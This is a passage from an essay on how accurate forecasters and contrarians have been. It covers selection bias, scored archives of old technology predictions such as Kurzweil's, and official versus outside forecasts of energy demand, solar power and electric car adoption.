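*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses statistics to show that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Its examples include the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis and the trial of Italian seismologists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists and cut the official's sentence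 to two years. A seismologist who had told the town to evacuate every week would not have faced those charges, but the warnings would not have helped residents tell when an earthquake was likely.

They show the problem with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which supplies a third of the variation, and chance, which supplies the rest. The "perfect" forecaster forecasts the predictable part exactly. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicts the long-run average. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The table gives the average size of each forecaster's errors.

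| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist's errors are about four times as large as the perfect forecaster's. On the largest 5%, the extremist's errors are smaller, and squared errors give the same ranking. An outcome gets into the top 5% mostly because chance pushed it up, which no forecaster could have predicted. The extremist's constant upward bias happens to match that luck. This distortion grows as outcomes depend more on chance, and chance probably has a large effect on which inventions become enormous successes.

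One remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened, so that false alarms are included. For example, we can count how many of the booms a person predicted came.

People who care mainly about extreme events can also use what Lerch and colleagues call proper weighted scoring rules. These work only for forecasts that give probabilities. A common one is

$$\text{score} = \int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

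Here $y$ is the outcome, $F(z)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of $z$ or less, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was $z$ or less and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the squared term is a Brier score for one yes-or-no question, such as whether more than half of households adopted a device. The weight $w(z)$ lets the scorer count some questions more than others. Someone interested only in huge successes could set it to 0 for adoption levels below half and to 1 above.

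The scorer must choose the weights before seeing the outcomes and then apply them to every forecast, including those about devices nobody bought. A forecaster who always predicted success then loses points on every failure. The full-list scores in the 100-technology example are the simplest case, with one question per technology.

This remedy does not work for most of the famous dissents. Edison gave no probability in 1878, and neither did Bell. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to fix the scoring of single-number forecasts.

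### How a few success stories change people's bets

Knowing about selection bias seems to do little to protect people from it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, recruited 1,650 people online and kept the 1,317 who passed their checks. Participants bet on whether a start-up founded by a college graduate or one founded by a dropout was more likely to become a "unicorn", a company worth over $1 billion. They would win a dollar if the founder they chose succeeded.

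Before betting, one group saw the names of five graduates who had co-founded Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp, another saw five dropouts who had co-founded the same companies, and a third saw no examples. Those who saw examples had to confirm that they knew the researchers had chosen those founders based on their education. All participants also had to confirm that the founders in the bet would come from a different, representative set.

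Among people who saw the graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw the dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. Of those who saw graduates, 85% said they were at least "fairly confident", as did 78% of those who saw dropouts. Many offered reasons why the kind of founder they had seen would do better, though the researchers had given them none.

This was a one-dollar bet about founders, and people might be more careful with a large investment or with a forecaster they planned to rely on. But the participants saw only a list of names with a warning attached, whereas books about visionaries tell stories and rarely include a warning.

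Lifchits and colleagues distinguish two kinds of selection, and both apply to contrarians. The familiar kind is looking only at successes. The other is picking the successes that have the feature the author wants to write about. In their illustration, 6 of 17 successes have some feature, but an author who shows readers only five successes can choose four that have it. In a typical book about innovation, the chosen feature is that experts said the technology would never work. Experts also correctly predicted some successes, as market researchers did with small computers in 1980, but hardly anyone tells those stories.

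Successes alone can still be informative under strict conditions. By Bayes' theorem, if a feature is three times as common in a representative sample of successes as it is among all attempts, an attempt with that feature is three times as likely to succeed as the average attempt. This reasoning supports contrarians only if successful technologies had an early optimist more often than failed ones. But nearly every technology has at least one, its inventor, so having one is almost no evidence that a technology will succeed.

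### What a bold forecaster can still add

Denrell and Fang's evidence comes from laboratory tasks and from economic indicators that economists forecast over months. Fang extends the warning to people who predict disruptive technologies, but the study had no data on them. This may matter because economists who forecast interest rates see much the same public figures, so an unusual forecast probably reflects how someone reads those figures. Knowledge about technology is less evenly shared. IBM's PC team knew more about its machine than IBM's planners did, and Odlyzko had measured internet traffic when most people were repeating a slogan about it. They were closer to the well-informed forecaster in the table than to the overreactor.

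Studies of stock analysts, like Clement and Tse's on bold earnings forecasts, also suggest that some dissent is informative. Michel and Pandes (2012), in *Are Analysts Really Too Optimistic?*, sorted companies by how far their analysts tended to forecast above their peers. The consensus earnings forecast was 30% more accurate for the fifth of companies with the most optimistic analysts than for the fifth with the least optimistic, and the first group outperformed the second in the stock market by 11.2% a year. The optimistic analysts seem to have been optimistic because they had useful information about the companies.

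Outsiders may also have an advantage. Simmons (2024) reports that Amir Goldberg of Stanford's business school and his colleagues used AI to search for ideas that were ahead of their time, and found them more often at the edge of a field than at its centre. This helps investors decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how often outsiders' strange ideas fail.

A dissenter's reputation also affects how strongly a later success indicates skill. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, modelled people whose early success brings them money and contacts that make the next success easier. In one of their examples, good performers succeed 60% of the time in the first round and poor performers 40%. After a failure, good performers still succeed 50% of the time, but poor performers only 20%. Someone who fails and then succeeds has a 62.5% chance of being good, almost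 the same as the 63.8% for someone who succeeds twice. With some other rates, the person who failed first is more likely to be good. So another correct forecast from a celebrated contrarian, when investors and newspapers help bring it about, may be weaker evidence of skill than a correct forecast from an unknown person who had no help.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, rejects ranking people by yes-or-no forecasts. He argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that skill at such forecasts doesn't lead to good results in the real world, where a few events bring most of the gains and losses. An investor who puts a dollar into each of the 100 technologies, and gets $20 back from each success, doubles the money while being wrong 90 times. This is a good reason to bet on long shots, but it gives us little reason to trust the bold forecaster's 60%.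 The calibrated forecaster would have made the same bets, because a 10% chance of $20 is worth $2 for each $1 bet.

Taleb's argument is stronger for disasters, where a false alarm may do little harm and a missed warning may be ruinous. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to him from proponents of forecasting tournaments, accepts that he has a different aim, which is to warn people about risks to a whole system even if that means many false alarms. It points out that nobody can decide how many false alarms to tolerate without some idea of how likely the disaster is. It also concedes that nobody knows how far training can improve people's estimates of such rare events.

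Finally, a forecast can be useful for the argument that comes with it. FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*'s finance blog, defended the economist Nouriel Roubini on these grounds. Roubini's 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund explained how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system, and the blog judged that the explanation would have been valuable even if the recession had been milder than Roubini expected. The blog also quoted the financial journalist Henry Blodget's similar defence of Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who had become famous for a 2007 warning about Citigroup and who in late 2010 predicted a wave of defaults on American municipal debt. The wave never came, but Blodget said the prediction sent dozens of analysts off to gather data. Whitney is only one vindicated contrarian, and an easy one to pick because the next big call failed. Still, anyone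 could have checked the municipal debt figures in 2010 without waiting to see whether the prediction came true.

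## Archives of old forecasts, scored

One way around the selection effect is to score every forecast in a book, a magazine or a period, including the ones nobody remembers. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) did this for Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects, of which there were 1,556 according to Armstrong's *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980). By the 1970s, fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, which fits the story of Marconi and radio.

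Wise found that general technical knowledge helped a little at most, and that knowledge of the specific field didn't help. Armstrong thought most expert forecasts were a waste of money, but he read the study as showing a slight advantage for people with experience in the field. Either way, the advantage was probably small, because if the predictions were split evenly between experts and others, a gap of much more than five percentage points would have been distinguishable from chance.

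The best-known archive is the list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century, published in *The Year 2000* (1967). For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast counted as right if its average rating was at least "Okay". About 45 of the 100 passed. The experts gave some of their best ratings to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

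Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2017) thinks they meant it, because they described a second, "less likely" list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range corresponds to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the forecasts on the first list were more than 83% likely. Giving each of those a 90% chance would have earned a Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better), worse than the 0.25 earned by giving each a 50% chance, which requires no knowledge of technology.

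It's harder to say whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Many people already expected businesses to use computers, and presumably few expected hibernation, but both forecasts count equally in the score.

### Scores from 10% to 76%

Fye and colleagues scored about 300 technology forecasts. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) applied the same method to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to energy, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) collected forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*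 (2017) checked the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked in four lists between 2001 and 2005.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length, either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 | The same | 36% |
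| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working version existed somewhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |
| Funk | 40 | Sales of more than $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 10% |

Most of the difference comes from the third column. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed, and a prototype that had passed its tests counted even if no army was using it. The two researchers also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". Under their rule, a 1996 forecast for 2020 was right if the technology arrived in 1997, but under the 30% rule it had to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Their 76% shows that forecasters in the 1990s had a good idea of what engineers could build, but it is weak evidence about adoption.

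Funk's test comes closer to measuring adoption, though it uses sales instead of users. Only data mining, electronic control of power grids, biometrics and distributed storage passed. Funk gave the magazine the benefit of broader terms than its own, looking up sales of "big data" and "smart grids". Fourteen picks had sales of under $100 million, and another seven, such as "enviromatics", were too vague to have a measurable market. The magazine also missed eight technologies with sales above $10 billion, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets.

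Funk blames the leading university researchers the editors consulted, and many of the picks, such as glycomics and T-rays, sound like academic fields. That explanation seems right, but ten to fourteen years is a short time in which to judge some of the picks. Funk put natural language processing at $1–5 billion and left out "universal translation" as too vague. Both look like much better picks now that phones translate speech and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

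The 30% rule has a quirk of its own, which is that the window grows with the forecast. Someone forecasting ten years ahead has to be within three years of the right date, while someone forecasting thirty years ahead can miss by nine. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed by assuming that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The average came to 21%, but it was 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one. The real forecasts were right 34% of the time at ten years and 37% of the time beyond twenty. Mullins concluded that accuracy didn't depend on the horizon. Compared with guessing, though, the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well and the longest ones only slightly better. (The guesses should really score lower than this, because many of the events never happened at all.)

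Mullins's team could establish the outcome of only 435 of the 761 forecasts that seemed clear enough to score. They then dropped the 12 with the largest timing errors, all of which were failures. If the forecasts they could not check were vaguer or stranger than the rest, the true success rate is probably below 36%.

### Computers, trends and a panel of experts

Forecasts about computers were more accurate than others in nearly every archive. Albright's judges marked about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication as right, against 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for sensors, networks and other information technology, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate, but couldn't explain why from their data.

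Albright attributes this to the steady rate at which computers had been getting cheaper and more capable, which anyone could see in 1967. Funk makes a similar point about the magazine's four successes, which all depended on cheaper chips or faster internet connections. The same explanation fits the market researchers of 1980, who expected sales of small computers to keep growing and made better forecasts than IBM's planners. In computing, then, the ordinary informed view was often good, and a dissenter needed an unusually strong reason to reject it.

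Mullins's comparison of methods gives more support to trends. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were right 49% of the time, and those from an expert panel 17%. All but one of the panel's forecasts came from a 1964 RAND study, an early use of the Delphi method. The 17% is therefore one of the few scores for a true consensus forecast, and it is slightly below the 21% for random guessing. Mullins writes in the summary that every method beat guessing, but the test could only have shown that a method was clearly worse than guessing, and it found no clear difference for the panel.

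This is only one panel, and some of its questions were hard to score. For example, it forecast a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. In Mullins's archive, only 19 of the panel's 58 forecasts had come true at all, compared with 52 of the 78 based on measured trends. This weakens Fye's finding that experts are good at judging whether something will happen.

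Another panel did better with easier questions. Kott and Perconti describe a study in which researchers checked 18 forecasts about mental health care from 1981 against what had happened by 2011. The panel had predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and nine wouldn't, and 13 of the 18 forecasts were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The questions were easier because the panel didn't have to give specific dates, and half of the forecasts were negative.

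### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, is probably the most famous optimistic dissenter on computers. He has argued since 1990 that technological progress speeds up because each technology helps to build the next. In 1997 Michio Kaku, a physicist who also writes about the future, called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous".

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were accurate. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. It cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as its source. The programmer Dan Luu scored the version of the list from that time and got an accuracy of 7%.

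The 12 near misses explain little of this, since Kurzweil would still have 78% without them. How strictly a scorer reads each prediction matters more. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. A scorer who checks whether dictation software worked in 2009 will mark this right, but one who checks whether people dictated most text will mark it wrong. Scorers who count invention as adoption can turn many misses into hits.

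Luu also scored nine predictions about software that Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, published in 2004. They scored 50% as written, and 78% to 89% with credit for being right about the general direction. Leniency therefore added about 30 to 40 points to forecasts that were modest and quite good. Kurzweil's were far bolder, so they could more easily be right about the direction and wrong about the details. The two counts of his record may also cover different predictions, since Wikipedia's list may not have contained the same 147.

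Other outside scorers gave Kurzweil marks between his own and Luu's. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, judged roughly half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 to be at least weakly true, and far fewer of those for 2019. Luu scored the forecasts by their literal wording, which may be harsher than most readers would be. But the outside scorers all gave Kurzweil much lower marks than he gave himself.

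Luu also traces some of the errors to their sources. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade the annual rise would exceed a year. The actual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The US rate therefore had to grow fivefold, rather than double, to meet his forecast, and the growth had been slowing down. Kurzweil made a similar mistake with computer chips by fitting an accelerating curve through data that included one point from before silicon. Chip engineers at the time correctly expected the recent burst of progress to be temporary.

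Trend extrapolation was the best method in Mullins's archive, and Kurzweil relies on trends more than almost anyone. The difference is that he assumed the trend would accelerate, and he assumed the same of fields where nobody had measured a trend like the one in computing. (His best-known date, 2029 for human-level AI, hasn't arrived yet.)

Kurzweil did no worse than his peers. To avoid choosing futurists by their results, Luu took them from Wikipedia's list. Luu gave Kaku 3% for the first part of a 1997 book and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score. Luu thinks these writers understood their subjects only superficially and didn't study their past mistakes.

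The forecasters who did well in Luu's comparison are weaker evidence, because Luu picked them from memory for having been right. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, has won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by taking the cautious side against someone with a strong opinion. He was lucky in at least one, a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left a month after the deadline. As Luu says, this strategy can't forecast a big change until the change is nearly certain. Still, in every bet Caplan beat someone who was confident enough to risk money.

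Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for reasons other than having been right. Arb found and scored hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks and, according to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, offered $5 for every entry it corrected in response to a reader's criticism. Karnofsky titled his assessment *The track record of futurists seems fine*, whereas Luu concluded that futurists have a bad record. They disagree partly about whom to count as a futurist and partly about how good a record has to be to count as fine.

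### What this says about dissent

These archives don't directly show whether contrarians did better than the consensus, because their compilers didn't record what other people expected when each forecast was made. Three indirect comparisons are possible.

Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were. This is evidence against two popular ideas, that sceptics are usually right because most new things fail, and that they are usually wrong because the world keeps changing. But many of the predictions of change must have agreed with the consensus rather than dissented from it, since most people between 1890 and 1940 expected more electricity, cars and aeroplanes.

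If fewer than half of the predictions of change came true, someone who bet against all of them would have won more than half the time. A reader who said that none of *Technology Review*'s picks would pass $10 billion would have been right about 29 of the 33 that Funk could measure. Yet the people in Wise's sample who predicted no change did no better than the others, possibly because people predict that something will stay the same only when it already looks likely to change. Edison's 1889 warnings about alternating current are an example.

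Non-experts did about as well as specialists in Wise's sample, but this is weak evidence of how often outsiders are right when they reject expert opinion, because most outsiders probably repeat what experts think. Suppose that nine in ten of their predictions follow the consensus and are right 45% of the time. If the remaining tenth, the real dissents, were right only 10% of the time, the outsiders' overall accuracy would be 41.5%. If the dissents were right 80% of the time, it would be 48.5%, only seven points higher.

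Timing errors bear most directly on whether contrarians did better than the consensus, since a consensus that was regularly too early would favour sceptical dissenters, and one that was regularly too late would favour optimists. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be early as late. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a 2012 follow-up with 2,092 forecasts found that events more often came sooner than predicted. Mullins's long-range forecasts were again evenly split between early and late.

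The apparent balance between early and late forecasts covers only events that had happened, because Mullins could not measure a timing error for the rest. Adding up the tables gives 236 such forecasts out of 423. The other 187 include events forecast for 1985 or 2000 that still hadn't happened by 2018, and none of the 187 is counted as early. Some of them predicted that a state of affairs would continue, so not all were too optimistic. But if most of them belong with the early errors, forecasts that were too early clearly outnumber those that were too late.

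Both sceptics and optimists could claim to have beaten the RAND panel. A sceptic who had answered "later than that, or never" to all 58 forecasts would have been right about at least the 39 that hadn't come true. But the other 19 came true about six years sooner than the panel expected, on average, so an optimist who had said "sooner" would have been right about most of those. Some of that gap may come from matching forecasts with things that already existed in 1964, such as the bazooka. If the pattern is real, the panel expected too many developments and underestimated how soon the successful ones would arrive. A dissenter would have needed to know which forecasts would come true to choose between "later" and "sooner".

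Optimistic dissenters may also get too little credit because the archives are incomplete. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone in their sources predicting them, which they call a serious gap. Funk looked for such misses and found twice as many large markets off *Technology Review*'s list as on it. Someone who forecast in 2003 that smartphones would become a $400 billion business would have been an optimistic dissenter compared with the magazine, but Funk's sample wouldn't include that forecast.

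A few forecasts in Kott and Perconti's list contradict each other. The novelist Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer, imagined in 1991 that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns by 2020. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, correctly predicted at the end of the decade that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have them. His forecast that neither would have laser weapons was less accurate, because armies were already testing lasers on vehicles by 2018. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare their forecasters, partly because it seemed unfair to score a novel.

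## Official and outside forecasts of energy technologies

The archives of old predictions rarely include a record of what other people expected at the time. The record is better for energy, because official bodies publish a consensus figure every year, and outsiders who disagree publish their own figures for the same quantity and date. Scoring these forecasts mostly requires looking up how much fuel people burned or how many solar panels they installed.

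### Energy demand and nuclear power

In 1972 the US Department of the Interior forecast that Americans would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000, but they used 103. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, about three and a half days of US energy use in 2000.) Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared actual use in 2000 with dozens of forecasts from the 1970s and found that it was at the very bottom of the forecast range.

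| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Department of the Interior, 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| The same forecaster's revision, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgensen, economists, 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| No change from 1972 | about 75 | −27% |
| Amory Lovins, 1976 | about 103 | almost none |

The 1972 forecast was a trend extrapolation that assumed energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, much as it had for two decades. Reaching 201 exajoules after 28 years at that rate implies a starting level of about 75 exajoules (201/1.036²⁸). A forecast of no change would therefore have missed by about 28 exajoules, compared with 98 for the official forecast.

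The trend broke after Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973. Americans responded by using energy more efficiently, and even after the embargo forecasters kept underestimating how much. Hudson and Jorgensen assumed energy prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but still overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Other researchers later found that models of this kind matched actual consumption only when given prices several times higher than the real ones.

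In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976), a physicist who worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, combined projections from government agencies, Exxon and the electricity companies' trade association. Under these projections, the United States would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and some 15 million electric cars by 2000.

He thought this future was unaffordable. By his figures, it took an investment of $200,000 to $300,000 to deliver the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day as nuclear electricity, but generally less than $8,000 to save a barrel a day. He also cited a study showing that known measures, such as insulation and better engines, could nearly double the country's energy efficiency by about 2000. The economy could then grow for decades while energy use stayed roughly constant.

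His total for 2000 was almost exactly right, but other parts of his scenario were wrong. He had energy use falling by the end of the century, but it rose by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2000. He also expected renewable sources to supply about a quarter of the energy, and they supplied 7%. His scenario had no nuclear power in 2000, when the country had 104 reactors. (Craig and colleagues put nuclear's actual share of energy at 22%, but their shares add up to 114%, and the true figure was about 8%.) Zero was still closer than 450, though a forecast that the roughly 60 reactors of 1976 would keep running would have been closer than either.

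Whether Lovins was forecasting at all is debatable. He called his proportions "only indicative and illustrative", and in Trellis' *Trip down soft energy path* he later describes the article as offering an alternative vision. The country at least partly followed his advice on efficiency, but did not follow his advice on renewables. He deserves credit for seeing that energy use could stop growing in step with the economy and that nuclear power would cost too much. His near-perfect total was partly luck. Resources for the Future was similarly lucky with its 1963 study, which got 1980 about right because growth was faster than expected in the 1960s and slower than expected in the 1970s.

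Lovins was a contrarian. In a survey, nearly 200 American energy experts graded 12 energy studies of the 1970s for quality. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his an E, the lowest grade and the only E they awarded, while those who worried more about the environment gave it an A minus. Both groups graded it long before 2000, and they seem to have judged it by whether they liked the conclusion.

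### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries set up after the embargo, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with the actual figures. Each edition starts from the solar capacity the world added in the latest year and holds annual additions at about that level. The next edition does the same from a higher starting figure. In effect, the IEA repeatedly forecast no change in annual additions while they were growing fast.

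Four projections show how large the errors were. A gigawatt (GW) of solar panels in full sunshine produces about as much power as a large nuclear reactor.

| Projection | New solar capacity per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2015 | Below the 2013 level, about 38 GW, until at least 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, 2019 | No more than 125 GW through 2024 | About 540 GW in 2024 |
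| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | A peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| IEA current-policies scenario, 2025 | About 540 GW on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The outcome figures are the IEA's own, as reported in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The United States added 43 GW in 2025, more than the whole world added in 2013. Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) gives a higher figure for world additions in 2025, almost 700 GW, which would exceed the peak that the net-zero scenario had for 2040.

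Outside forecasters did better. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the environmental group Greenpeace and the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance published projections in 2015 in which solar additions kept rising. However, Greenpeace's scenarios had the same weakness as Lovins's. They described a world that chose to abandon coal and nuclear power, but world coal use reached a record in 2024.

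Extrapolating the trend would also have beaten the IEA, but only with the right growth rate. Annual solar additions grew from roughly 0.6 GW in 2003 to 38 GW in 2013, or about 50% a year. At that rate, additions would have reached about 5,000 GW in 2025, eight times the actual figure and a far bigger error in gigawatts than the IEA's. Growth from 2010 to 2013 was slower, about 31% a year, and extrapolating it gives just under 1,000 GW, about 60% too high. The actual rate after 2013 was about 26%. The growth rate fell as solar got bigger, as it does on an S-curve, so a forecaster had to expect both continued growth and a falling growth rate.

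### Are the agency's scenarios forecasts?

The IEA replies to its critics that its scenarios aren't forecasts. Its main one, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, shows what would happen if governments carried out their stated plans. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, report the 2025 results in those terms. The stricter current-policies scenario counts only measures already in place.

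The 2015 figures can reasonably be defended because governments later did much more than they had announced. China added 368 GW in 2025, about 61% of the world's total. But these policy changes don't explain the whole error. The net-zero scenario assumed that governments would do whatever it took to end net emissions by 2050, and its peak was still only about 9% above what the world installed three years after publication.

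Companies that sell forecasts to investors also forecast too low, and they can't use the same defence. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* gives BNEF's 2019 solar forecast for 2021 as 124–157 GW, which BNEF later raised to 160–209 GW. BNEF, whose 2015 projection was rising, says its forecasts have almost always been close to or well below the actual figure.

*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, concluded instead that the IEA must be either politically constrained or ideologically biased. Neither easily explains why private forecasters made the same mistake. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland studied every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while the big errors were in solar and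 wind.

A likelier cause is that forecasters underestimated how fast solar would get cheaper. According to a summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, by Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford, the models that climate researchers used between 2010 and 2020 projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the cost by 23% and the second by 80%. Anyone who expected solar to stay expensive would also expect it to spread only as fast as governments paid for it.

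The IEA and outside forecasters still disagree about solar. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar for 2026 to 2031 (reported in Touriño Jacobo 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year if the period counts as six years, about the same as in 2025, or 720 GW if it counts as five, a fifth more. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect additions to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 and think they may reach 3,000 GW during the 2030s. Their forecast is roughly a trend extrapolation, since growth at the 2025 rate of 12% a year would pass 1,000 GW around 2030 and 3,000 GW around 2039. Additions will level off eventually, and the IEA's forecast of little or no growth will then be right, but after so many wrong forecasts that will be weak evidence of skill.

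### Electric cars

Forecasts of electric cars have been both too high and too low, sometimes at the same time. Most counts include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, but Brooks counts only cars that run entirely on batteries.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies and energy companies, mid-1970s | 15 million electric cars in the US by 2000 | A few thousand |
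| US government goal, 2011 | A million in the US by 2015 | About 400,000 |
| OPEC, the oil exporters' group, 2015 | 46 million in the world by 2040 | Passed in 2024 |
| IEA central forecast, 2016 | 23 million in the world by 2030 | Passed in 2022 |
| Tony Seba, 2017 | Every new vehicle in the world by 2025 | About a quarter of new cars |
| Brooks, 2018 | 30% of US car sales, no earlier than 2027 | About 8% in 2025 |
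| Chinese government target, 2020 | 20% of new cars in China by 2025 | Passed in 2022 |

OPEC had an interest in forecasting continued demand for petrol, and within a year it raised its forecast for 2040 to 266 million electric cars. The IEA had no such interest, but its error was almost as large. A dissenter who forecast faster adoption in 2016 would have been much more accurate than either.

The 2016 IEA forecast implied that electric cars would make up only a few per cent of sales in 2025, which was about 20 percentage points too low. Seba, whose research group RethinkX also expected robotaxis to take over by 2030, was about 75 points too high. Only Seba predicted the boom in electric cars, but anyone planning a car factory would have lost more money by relying on his forecast than on the IEA's.

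China's sales come closest to what Seba expected. Global Times' *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) reports that electric and plug-in vehicles made up 64.3% of new vehicle sales there in October 2026 and 54.8% over the first ten months of the year.

Worldwide sales of new-energy passenger cars (mainly battery-electric and plug-in hybrid) reached 21.34 million in the first ten months of 2026, 17% more than a year earlier, according to Sina's *崔东树：2026年1-10月中国新能源乘用车世界份额达到63.7%* (2026). At that rate, sales for the year would be around 26 million, nearly a third of the roughly 80 million cars the world buys. Other counts are lower. Krivevski's *Global EV Sales Hit 2.15 Million in September 2026* (2026) gives a monthly figure about a fifth below Sina's, and the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence reported that world sales returned to growth only in October (AsiaOne's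 *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026)). On those figures, the share is nearer a quarter.

In 2018, Brooks forecast that battery-electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. The share was 5.3% in early 2022 and between 7% and 9% from 2023 to mid-2025. It rose to 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit that expired on 30 September. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that his forecast now made him look like "an extreme optimist", and that battery-electric cars would struggle to reach even 10% of sales that year.

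Krivevski's figures suggest that this was right. North American sales in September 2026 were 44% lower than in September 2025. If US sales of battery-only cars fell as much, their share was about 6%. Brooks's forecast that the share would not reach 30% before 2027 will count as correct, but the date was much too early. Brooks was dissenting from more enthusiastic forecasts, which were even further off.

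Brooks's 30% forecast would have been more accurate for the world than for the United States. Counting plug-in hybrids, the world is reaching 30% of new car sales at about the earliest date Brooks gave for the United States. In Norway, battery cars alone had already reached 89% in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars. Brooks concludes that each country chooses how electric its cars become. A forecaster in 2018 could not have predicted from knowledge of batteries that Congress would end the tax credit in 2025.

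### Experts against a formula

Several groups have tested whether experts can forecast the cost of energy technologies better than a formula can. The formula usually comes from Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

$$C = a\,x^{-b}$$

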